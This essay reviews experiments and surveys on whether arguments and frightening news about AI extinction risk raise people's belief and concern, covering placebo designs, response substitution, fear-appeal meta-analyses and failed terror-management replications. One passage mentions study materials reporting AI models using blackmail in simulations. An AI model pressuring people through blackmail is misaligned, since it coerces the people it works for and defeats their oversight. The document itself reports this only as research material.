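MIRI advocates plain argument on the assumption that people who follow the reasoning will accept it and then become more concerned. Researchers can test this by questioning people before and after they read or hear the argument. Only a few studies have done so, and most had no comparison group, so how each study was done matters more than its main result.

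### Four essays and a placebo

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an early and unusually large test that Scott Alexander ran in 2016. He asked about 3,000 readers of his blog to read an essay and answer questions about AI risk. The last digit of a reader's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four argued that advanced AI could be dangerous. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, discussed whether we live in a simulation. Alexander included this unrelated essay as a placebo, to show how answers change when people have merely read something. He removed the authors' names, and 70 percent of readers said they finished their essay.

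Alexander's main question, chosen beforehand, was "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer rose by 0.5. Readers of the AI essays were significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, but he found no clear difference in effect among the four AI essays. A month later the average had fallen by about 0.2, leaving roughly two thirds of the effect.

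He also asked about separate steps in the argument, on the same kind of scale.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
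| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

These answers rose by 0.26 on average, about half as much as concern. One possible reason is that small changes along a chain add up. Suppose that each score were a probability, so that 5.7 meant 57 percent, and leave out the one-year question, since the argument doesn't need AI to improve that fast. The chance that all four remaining steps hold would then be

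before: 0.57 × 0.73 × 0.64 × 0.68 ≈ 0.18

after: 0.59 × 0.73 × 0.68 × 0.71 ≈ 0.21

The whole chain becomes about 15 percent more likely, though no single step rises by much more than 6 percent. Someone who cares about the conclusion could therefore become noticeably more concerned without changing her mind much about any one step. But the scores were not really probabilities, because Alexander labelled the ends of the scale "very unlikely" and "very likely". One reader complained that a 1 might mean 14 percent or 0.01 percent.

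The influence could also have run the other way, from concern to belief. The essays stressed different steps of the argument, but Alexander saw little sign that any essay was more persuasive on the steps it stressed. He suggested that readers who became more convinced in general might have raised all their answers. A commenter proposed that the essays had worked simply by bringing AI risk to mind. Other commenters called one essay dry and another badly put together, but both did about as well as the rest. These results are not what one would expect if readers had weighed the argument step by step.

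One commenter searched the published data for people who believed in the danger but weren't concerned about it. Four readers had given a 10 to human-level AI this century, to its turning hostile and to its winning, and had then rated their concern at 1 or 2, which was fewer people than the commenter had expected. Complete belief with almost no concern was thus very rare in this group, at least when Alexander asked about both within a few minutes. Even these four may not have been indifferent to their own deaths. At least one question asked people to assume that nobody made a particular effort to prevent the outcome, so a reader could give it a 10 and still trust that somebody would make the effort. Another commenter, who had answered similarly, expected a hostile AI to break itself before it did much harm.

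These readers were an odd group, though, because 60 percent already knew the debate fairly well and they were answering a writer they liked. One of them pointed out that some may have raised their scores to be polite. Another commenter counted the changes and found that 62 to 64 percent of people who read an AI essay had moved up, but so had 50 percent of people who read about simulations. The commenter didn't say which questions the tally covered. If the tally is right, most of the people who moved up would have done so without reading any argument about AI, and the essays' own effect was smaller than the 0.5 suggests. The one-month result is weaker still, because about 1,300 of the 3,600 people who took the first survey skipped the second.

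### News items and the chance of extinction

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, tested how news reports affected people with no tie to the subject. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes the group's ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. Each survey used one item, such as a *Vox* article or a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings. Before and after seeing it, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. People also listed events that might cause extinction, and on average 40 percent either ranked AI higher afterwards or added it to their list.

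The Observatory had no comparison group. It also scored the results generously by counting anyone whose estimate fell as showing "no effect", although the average rise includes these people. It recruited participants through Prolific and did not adjust the sample to match either country's population. One commenter warned that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and well educated.

Existential Risk Observatory's December 2022 surveys had no question about concern, but the group added one four months later. Its paper *AI X-risk in the News* covers seven more items, each shown to 50 Americans, who also rated their concern about extinction risk from 0 to 10.

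| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |

In the table, changes in concern only loosely match changes in people's estimates of how likely extinction is. The Fox News video raised estimates twice as much as the second *Time* article but raised concern only about half as much. Across all seven items the correlation is roughly 0.3, which chance could easily produce with so few items. Averaging may explain some of the mismatch. The typical viewer of the Fox video barely changed their estimate, so a few people who gave very high numbers probably account for most of the rise. With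 only 50 people per item, the table casts doubt on the idea that concern simply tracks probability but doesn't disprove it.

Both sets of surveys also questioned people right after they had read or watched something about AI killing everyone, when AI would naturally be on their minds. Before seeing any item, about 7 percent of the December group and 12 percent of the April group named AI as a possible cause of extinction. That is a rise of five points over four months in which ChatGPT filled the news, whereas 40 percent of people moved AI up their list within minutes of seeing a single article or video. Much of that effect would probably have faded by the following week.

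A more careful experiment shows how a comparison group can change what a result appears to mean. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little effect. But they also gave 97 Americans several pages about catastrophic risks, including a profile of Geoffrey Hinton and a report of AI models using blackmail in simulations. The analysis included only people who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about the texts. After reading, they rated AI's effect on society more negatively (down from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale) and thought safety testing could achieve less (2.17 to 1.85).

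Among people who read the warnings, agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell from 3.21 to 3.07, but Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after, and the later ones were harder to accept. People first said whether humans might come to rely on AI too much, and later whether humans might be unable to switch it off. Among people who read neutral texts, agreement fell further, by between 0.29 and 0.75. The warnings therefore seem to have strengthened belief in a loss of control, although Hou and colleagues did not formally test the difference between the groups. They also didn't measure worry.

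### The music argument

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports a test with an even stricter comparison. The research group, known for surveying AI researchers about the future of their field, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. People first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

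In the main round, 65 percent of people kept the same estimate, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24 percent.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out ten of the eleven arguments, one of which closely resembles MIRI's. The eleventh was a decoy that AI Impacts introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated the decoy the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked ninth at raising estimates, ahead of two of the real arguments.

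People may have rated the claim about music highly because it is true, ignoring whether it had anything to do with extinction. The ratings would then reflect the same loose agreement that makes opinion polls about AI hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate of the risk from 26 percent to zero, explaining that most people expect AI to turn out well. Only about 45 people read each argument in the main round, so the exact ranking is unreliable. But if people rate a claim about music as a good argument that AI could cause extinction, asking how compelling they find an argument does not measure whether they accept it.

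In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and only seven raised them, even though respondents often called the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. Voters will hear objections from the other side even if a campaigner leaves them out. A reader of the poll suggested printing a reply after each objection to see whether estimates recovered.

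The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. Button users started with much lower estimates. Two of the buttons were labelled "less than 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent", which may have made very small estimates seem normal.

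Buttons that each cover a range of probabilities also make changes look larger or smaller than they are. To calculate averages, AI Impacts treated each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range (the square root of the product of its two ends), so the 1–5 percent button counts as about 2 percent and the 5–25 percent button as about 11. Someone whose real estimate rose from 4.9 to 5.1 percent would register as a rise of nine points, while someone who went from 6 to 24 percent would register as no change. Because the average rise is only 1.3 points, distortions like these could account for a good part of it.

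The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. This surprised AI Impacts, because campaigners cite experts constantly. The wording may explain the result. Participants read that experts give substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", to extinction, but the average participant had just estimated 24 percent, so someone who takes experts seriously should then *lower* her estimate. Wilson's text about expert opinion, in the pilot where a story came first of four, also mentioned a 5 percent chance of extinction, and 80 percent of its readers said they were more concerned. The same number might make people think a danger is less likely and also worry about it more, if they are struck that experts believe in it at all, but the two texts differed too much in other ways to be sure. Some people also distrust AI experts as forecasters. One LessWrong commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an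 existential risk* thought their record was terrible.

### An evening at Harvard

The people in these studies encountered the argument on a page or a screen, but about 180 people heard it in person at Nate Soares's public book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares their opinions before and after. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand. One was that today's systems learn from human writing and might therefore understand human values better than earlier designs would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

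Attendees answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. 129 people answered before the event and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 of them. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

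The shift was largest among people who said they had known little about the subject.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

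(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

This makes sense if the argument was new to some of the audience and familiar to the rest. Alexander found weaker signs of the same pattern. Concern rose by 0.8 among readers who knew little, compared with 0.5 overall, though he could not rule out chance. The fall among Harvard's self-described experts comes from two people, too few to support a conclusion. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known before it. People who had just learned a lot may have realised how little they knew before, which would put some of those whose answers changed most in the "a little" row.

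Average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. An hour with a very confident speaker might equally explain it, and Soares himself says that listeners pick up the speaker's attitude.

The survey included the 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed, which left little room for an increase, and 96 percent agreed afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

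Of the 35 people who moved, 29 moved up. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift. This means the result is 3,734 times as probable if each person had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, the proportion observed, as it is if each was equally likely to move up or down.

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ 0.5³⁵ ≈ 3,700

So the movement was almost certainly not random. But we can't tell from the ratio whether the argument persuaded people or something else pushed them in one direction, such as politeness to a guest speaker, and the event had no comparison group that would separate the two. In Alexander's experiment, half of the placebo readers may have moved up after reading an essay about simulations, so the argument may not account for all of the movement at the event.

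The audience was also not typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was about 50 percent, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the measured rise is larger than the true one. Soares and Kestin were evaluating their own event. Soares, a co-author of the book, was the speaker, and Kestin hosted the conversation. They acknowledge the self-selection and the pressure an audience may feel to agree.

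Estimates went up at the talk even though Kestin put objections to Soares for 35 minutes, whereas printed objections turned a rise into a fall in the first AI Impacts poll. This may be because Soares could answer each objection, or because the audiences differed. The contrast still gives MIRI some reason to prefer debates to leaflets.

### Asking people whether they have changed

In Wilson's pilot, 79 percent of the 100 participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after about three minutes with a short text, and 2 percent said less concerned. Wilson took this as proof that public feeling is easy to influence, but his question offered three answers for "more", one for "no change" and one for "less". Someone answering at random would report greater concern 60 percent of the time and average 1.0 on his scale, compared with the participants' average of 1.5.

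A deeper problem with questions like this is that people asked how much their opinion has changed often report what their opinion is instead. Graham and Coppock (2021) call this response substitution in *Asking About Attitude Change*. They give the example of a 2017 Alabama poll, taken after several women accused the Senate candidate Roy Moore of sexual misconduct when they were underage, in which 29 percent of voters said the allegations made them *more* likely to support him. These voters were saying that they supported him anyway, since hardly any of them can have been won over by the allegations. In Graham and Coppock's experiments, people exaggerated the change much less if they could state their opinion first.

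A participant who had worried about AI for years could thus read Wilson's text, learn nothing and tick "much more concerned", because that was the closest option to "very concerned". Graham and Coppock recommend asking two questions instead, which here would be "How concerned are you?" and "How concerned would you have been if you had not read this?" People can guess wrong about the second, but the answers come closer to the results of randomized experiments. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compared the two methods after a new COVID variant appeared. When asked directly about change, 39 percent of people said they were more concerned, while the paired questions showed an increase for only 17 percent. If Wilson's 79 percent shrank in the same proportion, about a third of his readers would count as more concerned. There is no reason to expect the same proportion, but the calculation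 gives an idea of how much of his result could come from the question.

One chatbot argues for extinction risk and asks users to rate its answers on a scale that ends at "completely changed my mind". Its maker admits, in a discussion of the announcement post *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, that some AI safety researchers gave it high scores. They already agreed with it, so they were presumably expressing approval rather than reporting a change of mind.

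Response substitution should affect answers about all of Wilson's texts similarly, so the comparison among the texts, though small, is less suspect than the 79 percent figure.

### Which comes first

| Study | Belief | Concern | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | Five steps of the argument | Overall concern, 1–10 | Placebo essay |
| Otto | Chance of extinction, ranking of causes | Not asked | Nothing |
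| Existential Risk Observatory | Chance of extinction, ranking of causes | Concern, 0–10 | Nothing |
| AI Impacts | Chance of extinction or disempowerment, how compelling the argument was | Not asked | Music argument |
| Kestin and Soares | Chance of extinction or disempowerment, confidence | Only whether it should be a global priority | Nothing |
| Wilson | Not asked | Whether the text had changed it | Nothing |
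| Hou and colleagues | Loss of control, safety testing | Not asked | Neutral texts |

The studies' measures of belief are mostly measures of perceived risk. Only the AI Impacts question that the music argument defeated measured acceptance of an argument directly, though Alexander's questions about separate steps come close. The concern questions asked people to rate their own concern just after reading about a catastrophe. None asked how often people felt uneasy in daily life, so no experiment here measured the everyday worry that the polls cover.

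Only Alexander and the Observatory's second set of surveys measured both belief and concern, and both rose in each case. These results don't show that people became concerned because they had come to believe. Coppock and Green (2022) explain why in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, which examines whether changing one political opinion also changes related ones. If a message bears on two attitudes and both move, it may have changed the first, which then changed the second, or it may have changed each separately. An article that gives reasons to expect extinction also describes extinction, so the reasons could persuade a reader while the description frightens them. Concern might also come first, because according to the affect heuristic, people who feel that something is bad go on to judge it more dangerous.

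Statistical methods exist for dividing an effect between such routes, but Coppock and Green think the methods' assumptions are seldom plausible. The methods assume that nothing else influences both attitudes. An anxious temperament might well make someone quicker both to believe in a catastrophe and to worry about one, and researchers who didn't measure temperament would attribute the worry to the belief.

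A result is more informative when one attitude changes and the other doesn't, which is mostly what Coppock and Green found in their own experiments on political opinions. In an earlier experiment that they discuss, new information changed people's beliefs about how unequal incomes are but had little effect on whether they thought the economic system was unfair. If concern about AI works the same way, the schoolteacher's estimate could rise from 10 to 20 percent at Harvard without her worrying any more than before. But fear of extinction is more closely tied to expecting it than views of fairness are to income statistics, so the gap between belief and concern may be smaller for AI.

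## Whether fear persuades or makes people dismiss the message

The texts in those experiments differed in length, argument and author as well as in how frightening they were, so we can learn little about the effect of fear by comparing them. Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, deliberately varied the emotional tone. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read an article she wrote about the dangers of AI, and the fourth read nothing.

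### A fearful article and a hopeful one

All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe because people misused them or could not control them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and ended with hope. Participants then reported what they felt while reading, how credible they found the article, and how high they thought the risk was, from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

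The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among people who read nothing, 2 percent gave extinction risk a 7, compared with 9 percent of those who read the fearful article. Readers of the fearful article were a third as likely to answer 1. Roniger also asked how likely a catastrophe was within five and ten years, and the answers to all her questions about extinction followed the same pattern.

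But readers found the fearful article less credible, and people who doubted an article tended to see less risk. Roniger concludes that the article worked mainly by making people afraid, and that its lower credibility cancelled part of the effect.

As an invented example, suppose the fearful article leaves people 2 points more afraid than the hopeful one but is half a point less credible. Suppose also that each point of fear or credibility adds 0.4 to perceived risk.

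through fear: 2 × 0.4 = +0.8

through credibility: −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2

difference in perceived risk: +0.6

In this example, the frightening version raises perceived risk more than the hopeful one, but the difference would be larger if readers believed both equally. If the frightening version had instead lowered credibility by 2 points, the two effects would have cancelled out, and a researcher who looked only at perceived risk would have concluded that tone made no difference.

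Roniger's evidence for the two paths is weaker than her evidence for the overall result. She assigned the articles at random, so the fearful article probably did cause both the higher perceived risk and the lower credibility. But she did not randomly assign how afraid readers felt or how much they believed, so Coppock and Green's objection to dividing an effect between paths applies here too. Nobody knows how much the lower credibility weakened the article's overall effect.

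It is also unclear whether fear is what damaged credibility. The study used only one article for each emotion, so any other difference between the texts could be responsible. The hopeful article described people working on the problem, and readers may have trusted it because it seemed balanced. If so, a campaigner could lose less credibility by keeping the frightening facts and adding what researchers are doing about them. The mixed article was close to a test of this approach, and it raised perceived risk less than the fearful article did.

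### Regulation, a pause and reading more

Roniger also asked whether people wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development. Finally, she asked how likely they were, in the next six months, to look for more information or start a conversation about the risks.

| Outcome | Which article did best | What went with a higher answer |
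|---|---|---|
| Perceived extinction risk | Fearful | Fear, and finding the article credible |
| Support for a federal agency | Hopeful, but the three were too close to separate | Fear, finding the article credible, and thinking regulation would work |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fearful | Fear (people who felt hopeful were less supportive) |
| Intention to read or talk about the risk | Fearful and hopeful both beat no article | Either fear or hope |

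All three articles increased support for a federal agency. The hopeful one had a slight lead even though frightened people were more supportive, apparently because its readers had more faith in regulation and in the article. The invented example can produce the same reversal. Suppose that a point of fear adds only 0.1 to support for regulation, a point of credibility adds 0.2, and a point of belief that regulation would work adds 0.3. If the fearful article also leaves people half a point less convinced that regulation would work, then

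(2 × 0.1) − (0.5 × 0.2) − (0.5 × 0.3) = −0.05

and the hopeful article comes out just ahead. So the better tone depends on what the campaigner wants. Someone asking for a pause might choose the fearful article, since a pause makes most sense to people who see no other protection. Someone asking for a regulator needs an audience that thinks a regulator could do the job.

Republicans in the sample saw more risk from AI than other people did but were less supportive of regulating it, so here too perceived risk was a poor guide to support for regulation. Frightening them further would target their perception of risk, which was already higher than other people's.

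The effects on people's intentions to read or talk about the risk were small, but readers of the fearful article said they were more likely to look for information than people who had read nothing. This is some evidence against the claim that fear makes people turn away. However, Roniger paid the participants and expected them to read the article before answering. An experiment like this misses much of the avoidance that would happen outside it, such as closing a frightening web page after reading the headline.

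Roniger calls the work "highly imperfect". She had one summer for it, tested many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose among statistical methods. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests of things with no effect should expect about one to look significant at the usual threshold. The result for perceived risk is the most reliable because it appeared on several questions, though people who give a high answer to one such question tend to give high answers to the others. The explanations in the last column of the table are much less reliable.

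### Articles meant to alarm

Hou and colleagues had a different reason for alarming people. They found that describing AI in human terms hardly changed opinions, but this could have been because nothing people read in a single sitting does. To rule this out, they had included a "doomsday" group, whose articles compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. They expected these articles to have an effect because earlier research by Palm and colleagues (2025) suggested that emphasising risk can shape how people see AI.

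Reading the articles in a single sitting gave people a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had shifted as if they hadn't. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was about 37. But the evidence favoured no change in how much people blamed users and developers for harm, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers, so the articles didn't simply make people answer every question more negatively.

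The fall in confidence could be a problem for campaigners, since one of the laws they ask for would require independent testing. If a frightening article persuades the teacher that AI is dangerous but also that testing it is useless, she has less reason to call her senator. However, the questions about testing and loss of control changed between the two surveys, so part of the fall may come from harder questions. The question about society stayed the same, which makes that result more trustworthy. Without measures of fear or credibility, nobody can tell whether the fear or the facts changed people's minds.

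### What fear appeals do on other subjects

Research on other dangers is far more extensive. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none at all. The researchers merged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one measure of persuasion.

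On average, the frightening messages moved people in the intended direction by d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread of answers within a group). The last column of the table converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the more frightening message was more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. This chance would be 50 percent if there were no effect.

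| Messages | d | Chance of being more persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 58% |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 62% |
| Without one | 0.21 | 56% |
| Stressing both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 61% |
| Stressing severity only | 0.23 | 56% |
| Asking for a single action | 0.43 | 62% |
| Asking for repeated action | 0.21 | 56% |

A warning about extinction conveys a severe threat but little sense of personal risk, because the speaker can't point to anything in the listener's life that makes her especially vulnerable. It often comes with no convincing remedy. If the average results from studies of fear appeals apply here, such a warning should persuade people a little, and a campaigner could improve it by describing a law that would work and asking listeners to make one phone call.

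Only 71 of the samples measured how afraid people were. In those samples, the messages raised fear by a full standard deviation but persuasion (agreement or action) by only 0.30 standard deviations.

These results contradict the more pessimistic predictions about fear appeals. Messages without a statement about efficacy worked less well, but on average they still worked. In 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). Witte's model predicts that increasing the threat in a message will eventually do harm, but the average shows no such effect. However, the margin of error runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a fair amount of harm or benefit remains possible. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that researchers have identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

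Results varied widely between individual experiments. In a 1966 experiment by Chu, the effect of fear rose from 0.36 when efficacy was low to 0.52 when it was medium and 1.71 when it was high. Wong and Cappella (2009) found that a frightening message had almost no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). In a small 1965 experiment, Powell varied who was in danger. A threat to the listener's family persuaded people (0.84), a threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01), and a threat to the listener backfired (−0.52). Each of these three figures comes from fewer than 30 people, so it would be unwise to base a campaign on the differences. But an AI takeover would threaten the listener, their family and the nation, and a speaker can choose which to mention.

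### The critics of fear appeals

Some health psychologists think this optimism is mistaken. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) argue that frightening people changes their behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". Like Witte, they expect people who feel unable to deal with a threat to react defensively.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), a stricter meta-analysis, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Only six studies qualified, but they address a weakness in the larger analysis. That analysis mostly compares different studies with one another, so messages that mention efficacy may do better in it because they concern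 easier problems.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In the exchange that followed, both agreed that frightening messages have small effects at best on people who doubt they can do anything, unless something also removes the doubt. They still disagreed about whether such messages merely fail or do harm. A later meta-analysis of behaviour complicated the advice to remove that doubt. It found that fear appeals worked no better when they assured people that they were capable of the recommended action. The finding leaves open whether it helps to tell people that the action would succeed, which is the harder question about AI because anyone can take an action such as making a phone call.

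How this dispute applies to AI depends on what readers already believe about efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained a statement about efficacy, but not what its audience already believed. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus probably knows that a vaccine exists and works, so leaving this out of the leaflet makes little difference. A reader who learns that superintelligence may kill everyone has no such knowledge. The average of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement may therefore be too high for AI, and the critics' results for people with low efficacy may be a better guide.

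The participants in the larger analysis also differ from the voting public. Their average age was about 23, and two thirds were female. Most of the messages concerned health or safety. Climate change would be a closer comparison to AI risk, because it also threatens everyone and nobody can stop it alone. Tannenbaum and colleagues do not report climate change separately, but their 13 samples on the environment or society had an average effect of 0.24, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.45. That is close to the overall average, which is mild evidence that fear appeals can also work for shared problems.

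### Do people shut out reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that people avoid reminders of death comes from terror management theory, which psychologists proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people, unlike most other animals, know that they will die, and they control the resulting terror by believing in a culture that gives their lives a purpose beyond survival. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that culture more strongly.

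Later versions of the theory added that people respond in two stages. They first push the thought of death away, for example by disputing the information that prompted it. The thought still affects them after they stop paying attention to it, and they look for ways to feel valuable or defend their beliefs. Applied to AI, this would mean that someone who hears a warning about extinction might first find reasons to doubt it and then hold more tightly to whatever she already believed about technology, markets or her country.

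In 1994, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked Americans to reflect on their own death and then judge two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. Thinking about death strengthened their preference for the patriotic writer. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories followed detailed advice from researchers who had worked on the theory behind the experiment, and the others designed the study themselves from the published description. Neither group found the effect. The overall estimate was 0.07, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.17.

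Klein and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the theory. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and at least one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study then. An essay about America may not have worked as usual in those months. But a later reanalysis handled the same data in many reasonable ways, and most of them gave evidence against the effect, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed replications, one with 101 Norwegians and one with 784 Americans.

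Hundreds of other published studies did find the effect, but it is hard to know how many to believe. Early studies often had very few participants, and journals prefer positive results. A preprint called *Managing the terror of publication bias* examined the p-values of 860 studies. Real effects produce many very small p-values, whereas selective reporting tends to leave a cluster just under the threshold for significance. The preprint concludes that at least some of the effects are real. A psychologist who has argued with the theory's supporters for more than three decades also reports finding the effect over a dozen times in his own laboratory.

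Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in an article also called *Managing the terror of publication bias*, extended the work by using several methods to correct for missing negative results. They describe the evidence from replications as conflicting. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher and suggests that the review may be "the nail in the coffin" for the theory.

In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that people first push thoughts of death away, collecting data from 3,447 people in 22 laboratories. Some participants wrote about their own death and others about dental pain. Half then went straight to a word puzzle, while the rest first read a short article about a renovated hotel and answered questions about it. One version of the puzzle contained fragments such as COFF _ _, which could become "coffee" or "coffin".

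People who went straight to the puzzle wrote slightly more words like "coffin", when they should have written fewer if people suppress thoughts of death at first. After the hotel article, people who had written about death completed 0.2 fewer death-related words out of a possible six. Rife and colleagues count this as evidence against initial suppression. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* goes further and argues that researchers added the assumption after the fact to explain why their effects appeared only after a delay.

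A reasonable objection to both large replications is that their reminders of death may have been too weak to trigger defensive reactions. In Rife's study, writing a few sentences about death barely brought it to mind. In a different version of the puzzle, only 23 percent of people who had just written about death produced even one death-related word. A book that tells a mother her children will probably die is a much stronger reminder. It also predicts the end of the culture that is supposed to comfort her, since nobody would be left to carry it on. None of these experiments asked people to imagine losing both their children and their culture.

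### Warnings that mention death

A more practical question for communicators is whether a warning persuades less when it mentions death. Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted their samples by whether the message mentioned death and by how long researchers waited before measuring the effect.

| When researchers measured persuasion | Message mentioned death | Message did not |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | 0.16 (70 samples) | 0.34 (124 samples) |
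| 1 to 14 days later | 0.79 (5 samples) | 0.02 (18 samples) |
| More than 14 days later | 0.35 (14 samples) | 0.46 (13 samples) |

Terror management theory predicts that messages about death will do poorly at first and better later. The values in the middle column rise after the first day, but Tannenbaum and colleagues count the prediction as unsupported because the margins of error overlap. This is a demanding test, because two estimates can differ by more than chance would explain even when their margins of error overlap. In the top row, messages that mentioned death were about half as persuasive as the others. The published margins of error imply that a gap that large would arise about one time in fifty if mentioning death made no difference.

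This gives some support to Trippenbach and colleagues, but the gap may be due to chance, since anyone who searches a table for interesting gaps will sometimes find one. Messages that mention death may also concern subjects on which people are harder to persuade, such as smoking. Even in the top row the effect was positive, so the messages still persuaded people on the day they heard them.

The evidence therefore largely undermines the strong claim that mentioning death makes an audience dismiss the message. The broader theory has failed its largest tests, and people seem to think of death most readily right after a reminder. Roniger's fearful readers, who had just learned how AI might wipe out humanity, saw more risk and wanted more information. Mentioning death may still reduce a message's immediate effect. If so, a campaigner who has to mention extinction has some reason to spend more words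 on the remedy.

### How long fear lasts

Campaigners need concern to last until an election or a vote in Congress, but the research covers persuasion much more than fear. In the bottom row of the table, messages still had an effect more than two weeks later, which is encouraging. But each row comes from different studies, and only 27 samples were measured that late. Researchers may be more likely to wait two weeks when they have a strong message or a whole campaign to evaluate. The figures also combine attitudes, intentions and behaviour, any of which can outlast the feeling that produced it. For example, a frightened smoker may throw away her cigarettes and still not smoke after the fear has faded.

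Thoughts can fade much faster. In the experiment by Rife and colleagues, reading an article about a hotel made thoughts of death come to mind slightly less readily, though they found no consistent relationship between this effect and reading time. Someone who watches a frightening video about AI and then scrolls to a recipe is in a similar position.

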